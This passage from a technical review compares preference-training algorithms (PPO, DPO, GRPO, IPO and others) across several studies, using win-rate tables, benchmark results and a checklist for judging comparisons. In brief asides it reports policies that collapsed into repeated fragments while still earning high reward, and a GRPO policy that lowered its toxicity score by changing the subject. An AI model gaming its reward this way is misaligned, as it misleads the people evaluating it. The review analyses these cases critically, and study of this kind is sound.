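Part of the disagreement probably comes from $\lambda$, a PPO setting that controls how PPO estimates each token's advantage. At $\lambda=1$, PPO uses the reward that followed the token, and at lower values it relies more on the value function's predictions.

In *Back to Basics*, lower values of $\lambda$ led to lower reward. The vanilla policy gradient in the table is PPO with $\lambda=1$ and no clipping, and its win rate with Llama was 52.3%, compared with 32.0% for PPO. Removing the clip alone made little difference, so $\lambda$ is the most likely cause of that 20-point gap. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which makes their PPO closer to the vanilla policy gradient than to the PPO that scored 32.0%. But the vanilla policy gradient trailed DPO by almost ten points, so $\lambda$ can't explain the whole reversal.

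Xu and colleagues also modified a basic PPO run by normalising the advantages, raising the batch size from 64 to 512, and slowly moving the reference policy toward the current one. Together, these changes raised the held-out score on HH only from 0.706 to 0.718, and the basic version already beat DPO.

The same changes determined whether PPO helped or hurt programming performance. The 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, a set of coding tasks, within five attempts. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, the larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and the moving reference policy raised it to 44.4%. A study that tested only basic PPO would therefore have concluded that PPO makes models much worse at coding.

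DPO had less tuning in that study. Its main runs used one learning rate and one KL coefficient with several batch sizes, and a separate test of three KL coefficients found little difference on HH. On CodeContests, a harder programming benchmark, DPO solved 0% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, and PPO 22.4%. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code. This is good evidence that those runs failed, but weaker evidence that DPO can't work on code.

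A much larger search did not settle PPO's rank. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. The policies were 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, trained on TL;DR and HH against a reward model of the same size. A further set of summarisation runs used a rule-based reward that combined a length penalty and overlap with a human summary.

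Each algorithm had a grid of three settings with up to three values each. The researchers used reward and overlap with human summaries to choose the best runs. Two reward models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, then compared the chosen policies with the SFT model. The larger one judged 200 prompts for each policy. These are the win rates for PPO and the five algorithms that the paper recommends:

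| Algorithm | TL;DR, 2B scorer (%) | TL;DR, 7B scorer (%) | HH, 2B scorer (%) | HH, 7B scorer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 62 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| IPO | 66 | 69 | 48 | 51 |
| Best-of-$n$ cloning | 64 | 68 | 52 | 58 |
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |

Best-of-$n$ cloning trains the policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses. Only GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE with a baseline did well on both tasks. IPO performed about as well as the SFT model on HH, so it ranks among the leaders because of its summarisation results.

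With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is clear, but its six-point lead over DPO could be due to chance. Spangher and colleagues put the larger judge's accuracy at 70%. If the judge were equally accurate whichever summary was better, correcting for its errors would raise DPO's win rate from 69% to 98% and GRPO's from 75% to an impossible 113%. The judge was therefore either more than 70% accurate on these pairs or biased towards the trained policies.

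The grid for PPO varied the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature, but not $\lambda$ or the batch size, which had made a large difference in the earlier papers. Giving each algorithm a similar number of runs is fair only if the search covers the settings that matter. The best learning rate was usually the lowest in the grid, so even lower rates might have done better.

Some policies collapsed and still earned high rewards. In one published example, a policy responded to a summary request by repeating the fragment "increa" dozens of times. Runs were chosen partly by reward, so collapsed policies could have been among those chosen, which is a good reason to read samples before trusting a win rate.

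### New responses, not only the loss

Spangher and colleagues tested online DPO, so its good result there can't be compared directly with the weaker results of offline DPO in other studies.

In Xu and colleagues' HH results, iterative DPO closed 63% of the gap in scores between offline DPO and PPO. On a safety dataset, offline DPO from an SFT model trained on unrelated instructions gave safe answers 55.4% of the time. Further SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% after four rounds, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, although a separate reward model rated PPO's answers as more helpful.

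Much of PPO's lead over offline DPO in the older papers may come from training on newly generated responses, which DPO can do too. Tang and colleagues later found that online data gave better results than offline data when the loss was the same. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO matched or beat GRPO on one chat benchmark, while offline DPO was far behind.

The programming results are an exception. On APPS, iterative DPO trained on newly generated programs, with nearly perfect labels from running them against tests. With the settings used, it still solved fewer problems than the SFT model at all three model sizes.

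### The average hides differences between tasks

In the same-label comparison described earlier, Ivison and colleagues did the final evaluation without the training reward model, scoring PPO and offline DPO on 11 benchmarks of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. PPO's average lead of 0.7 points is small but fairly consistent, with a 95% interval of about 0.05 to 1.3 points if the five datasets are treated as independent repeats.

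| Type of benchmark | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO did better on coding and DPO did better on truthfulness, so researchers who tested only one of the two would recommend different algorithms. PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering, which may explain part of their lead on reasoning problems.

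PPO's lead over DPO in safety comes entirely from one dataset. With votes from Chatbot Arena as training data, PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO scored 67.3, though both methods made the starting model less safe. On the other four datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower than DPO.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, a difference of 9.5 points. Two papers that train on different data can easily disagree about a difference between algorithms of less than one point.

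The effect also depends on model size. In Xu and colleagues' runs on introductory APPS problems, PPO was 0.6 points worse than SFT with 7 billion parameters, 2.7 points better with 13 billion and 5.8 points better with 34 billion. These results come from one training recipe, so they don't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to apply a ranking from small models to large ones. Li's OXRL study supports similar caution for mathematics, although answer format complicated its results.

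### How much scorer exposure explains

Differences in tuning, length, data and task explain the disagreement over PPO and DPO better than policies training against their own scorer. *Back to Basics* compared the two methods using GPT-4, Xu and colleagues used a held-out reward model, GPT-4 and people, and Ivison and colleagues used benchmarks. They still disagreed, although none of them relied on the training reward model to rank the two methods.

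Exposure remains a concern where the training reward model also scores the online methods or selects their checkpoints. It may also affect Spangher and colleagues' results, because their 2-billion-parameter scorer matches the description of the training reward model. However, every algorithm did at least as well under the 7-billion-parameter scorer on both tasks, and algorithms that exploited the smaller model would tend to do worse under the larger one. The two scorers belong to the same model family, so a shared bias could still have raised both sets of win rates.

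### Comparisons from 2026

In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six algorithms on three instruction-tuned models. They trained with LoRA on versions of UltraFeedback suited to each algorithm. GPT-5.4-mini then scored 80 conversation turns per model on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn questions.

| Policy | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
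|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.84 | 6.33 | 7.35 |
| PPO | 4.94 | 6.23 | 7.37 |
| DPO | 4.70 | 6.45 | 7.39 |
| GRPO | 4.69 | 6.36 | 7.35 |
| SimPO | 4.59 | 6.62 | 7.33 |
| KTO | 4.70 | 6.31 | 7.28 |
| ORPO | 4.70 | 2.12 | 5.41 |

PPO, SimPO and DPO each come first on one model. The scores of PPO, DPO and GRPO never differ by more than 0.25 points. If the scores of individual turns have a standard deviation of 2, an average over 80 turns has a standard error of 0.22, so these differences are too small to rank the three. Most of the trained policies also score about the same as the model they started from, so there is little improvement to compare.

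ORPO's collapse on Llama and Qwen is the only large effect. In Li's experiment with DPO variants, ORPO had the highest average of the 20 tested, so the collapse here is more likely due to its settings than to a general defect in the algorithm.

Sinha and colleagues mainly studied how training changes a model internally. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict which of two responses was preferred in the data. Probe accuracy rose after KTO and GRPO, changed little after PPO and SimPO, and fell after DPO and ORPO on Llama and Qwen. But those two models' MT-Bench scores were slightly higher after DPO than before. Probe accuracy is evidently a poor guide to which policy writes better answers.

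A second 2026 study found a clear winner on a narrower task. *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to produce less social bias. The PPO and GRPO runs used about 21,000 prompts and a small custom reward model, while the method the paper calls DPO used pairs of responses and the IPO loss. The final scores came from outside benchmarks. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts measure toxicity in open-ended text, and BBQ tests whether a model avoids stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

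| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO (IPO loss) | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD toxicity, lower is better | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, lower is better | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| BBQ accuracy | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

GRPO did best on all three, and its lead over each of the other two algorithms was significant in paired tests. These tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs.

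GRPO's lead depended on generating four responses per prompt. With two, its BOLD toxicity was 0.024, worse than DPO's 0.022, and it also fell behind DPO on the other two benchmarks. In an additional test, online DPO hardly changed the starting model, with a BOLD score of 0.029. This could easily be because the initial learning rate, $10^{-6}$ for all the methods, was too low for online DPO.

Some of the reward model's training sentences came from BBQ, so BBQ is not a fully held-out test for PPO and GRPO. Guessing among BBQ's three answer choices would score 33%, more than any of the Phi-2 policies in the table. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO again had the lowest toxicity but the worst BBQ accuracy, 47.2% against 48.7% for the starting model.

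A toxicity score can also favour evasion. Given a hostile sentence about a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO policy changed the subject to a friend who had served in the US Army. Changing the subject lowers toxicity, but a score that also measured relevance might rank another policy higher.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that DPPO achieved a higher reward than GRPO with the same Skywork reward model. This result concerns only optimisation and does not show how either method would compare with SFT or DPO.

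### When DPO and reward-based training reach different policies

DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum only under several conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the pairs must cover the possible responses well enough. The policy and the reward model must both be able to represent the true reward, and both training runs must find their optimum. Each condition can fail in practice, and different failures can favour different methods.

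#### Responses outside the data

Xu and colleagues prove that any policy PPO reaches by perfectly optimising a fitted reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but not every policy that minimises the DPO loss can be reached this way. In their example with three possible responses, the reference policy gives the third zero probability, and the only labelled pair prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss is minimised whenever the policy gives the second response zero probability, even if it gives 90% to the third. PPO can't reach that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

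The example depends on the reference policy giving the third response zero probability. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, and a bad enough reward model could then lead PPO to the same policy. Suppose the reference policy gives the third response a probability of 1%, and the reward model scores the first response 2 points above the second. PPO's optimal policy would give the third response 90% if the reward model scored it about 6.2 points above the first at $\beta=1$, but only 0.6 points above it at $\beta=0.1$.

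PPO protects against responses outside the data only if the penalty is strong enough and the reward model doesn't greatly overrate them. DPO's loss gives no such protection. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 11% to 23%, while PPO kept such responses unlikely.

#### Limited policies and limited reward models

The two approaches can also differ when labels are unlimited. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 2 and −2. The reference policy gives A a probability of one half and gives B and C a quarter each. The policy can't distinguish B from C, so training has to raise or lower both their probabilities by the same factor. The reward model scores all three responses correctly.

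With $\beta=1$, PPO's best policy is the reference policy, because B and C together have an average reward of 0, the same as A. DPO's best policy depends on which pairs the dataset contains. If 90% of the pairs compare A with B and 10% compare A with C, A loses about 80% of the time. DPO then raises the joint probability of B and C from 50% to 80%. The average reward stays the same, but the policy now diverges from the reference by 0.2 nats.

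If B and C appeared equally often in the pairs, as they would in responses sampled from the reference policy, DPO would also leave the policy unchanged. This is one way new responses can help DPO even when the old labels are accurate.

Suppose instead that the policy can distinguish B from C but the reward model can't. The reward model scores both about 1.4 points above A, so PPO makes the harmful response C more likely, while DPO learns the correct order from the pairs. Reward-based training therefore has an advantage when the reward model is more accurate than the policy's implicit reward. The advantage shifts to DPO when the reward model misses information that the policy could have learned directly.

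The experiments of Sun and colleagues fit this account, since RLOO beat DPO when RLOO trained on the gold reward model and fell behind when it used a reward model learned from the preference pairs. The improvement Ivison and colleagues got from a larger reward model also fits. Neither study tested the account directly, and poor tuning could produce the same pattern.

### Judging a new comparison

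The first four questions in this table matter most, because a problem with any of them can reverse a ranking no matter how many prompts the study uses.

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did any method train on the final scorer? | The scorer had no part in training, labelling or selection | The training reward model ranks PPO or GRPO against DPO or SFT |
| Did the methods have the same information? | DPO and the reward model learned from the same labels | PPO used a stronger reward model fitted to other data |
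| Is DPO online or offline? | The study includes both versions | The study credits the loss for a gain that new responses could explain |
| How thorough was the tuning? | Each method had a similar number of runs over its own important settings | All methods share one learning rate, or the best value lies at the edge of the grid |
| How did the researchers choose checkpoints? | They used separate validation prompts and a separate scorer | They chose the highest training reward on the test prompts |
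| How long and how varied are the responses? | The paper reports length, repetition and samples | One policy writes 16 tokens and another 104, with no correction |
| Could chance explain the difference? | The paper reports paired intervals and several training runs | The ranking depends on a few points, 100 prompts or one run |
| How far did each policy move? | The paper plots scores against KL divergence from the same SFT policy | The paper compares only final checkpoints |
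| Do other scorers agree? | A scorer from another family and a blinded human check give the same order | Two related scorers agree, and nobody has read the responses |
| Does the result apply to the reader's own case? | The model size, task and language resemble the intended use | The paper draws a general conclusion from one small model or one narrow task |
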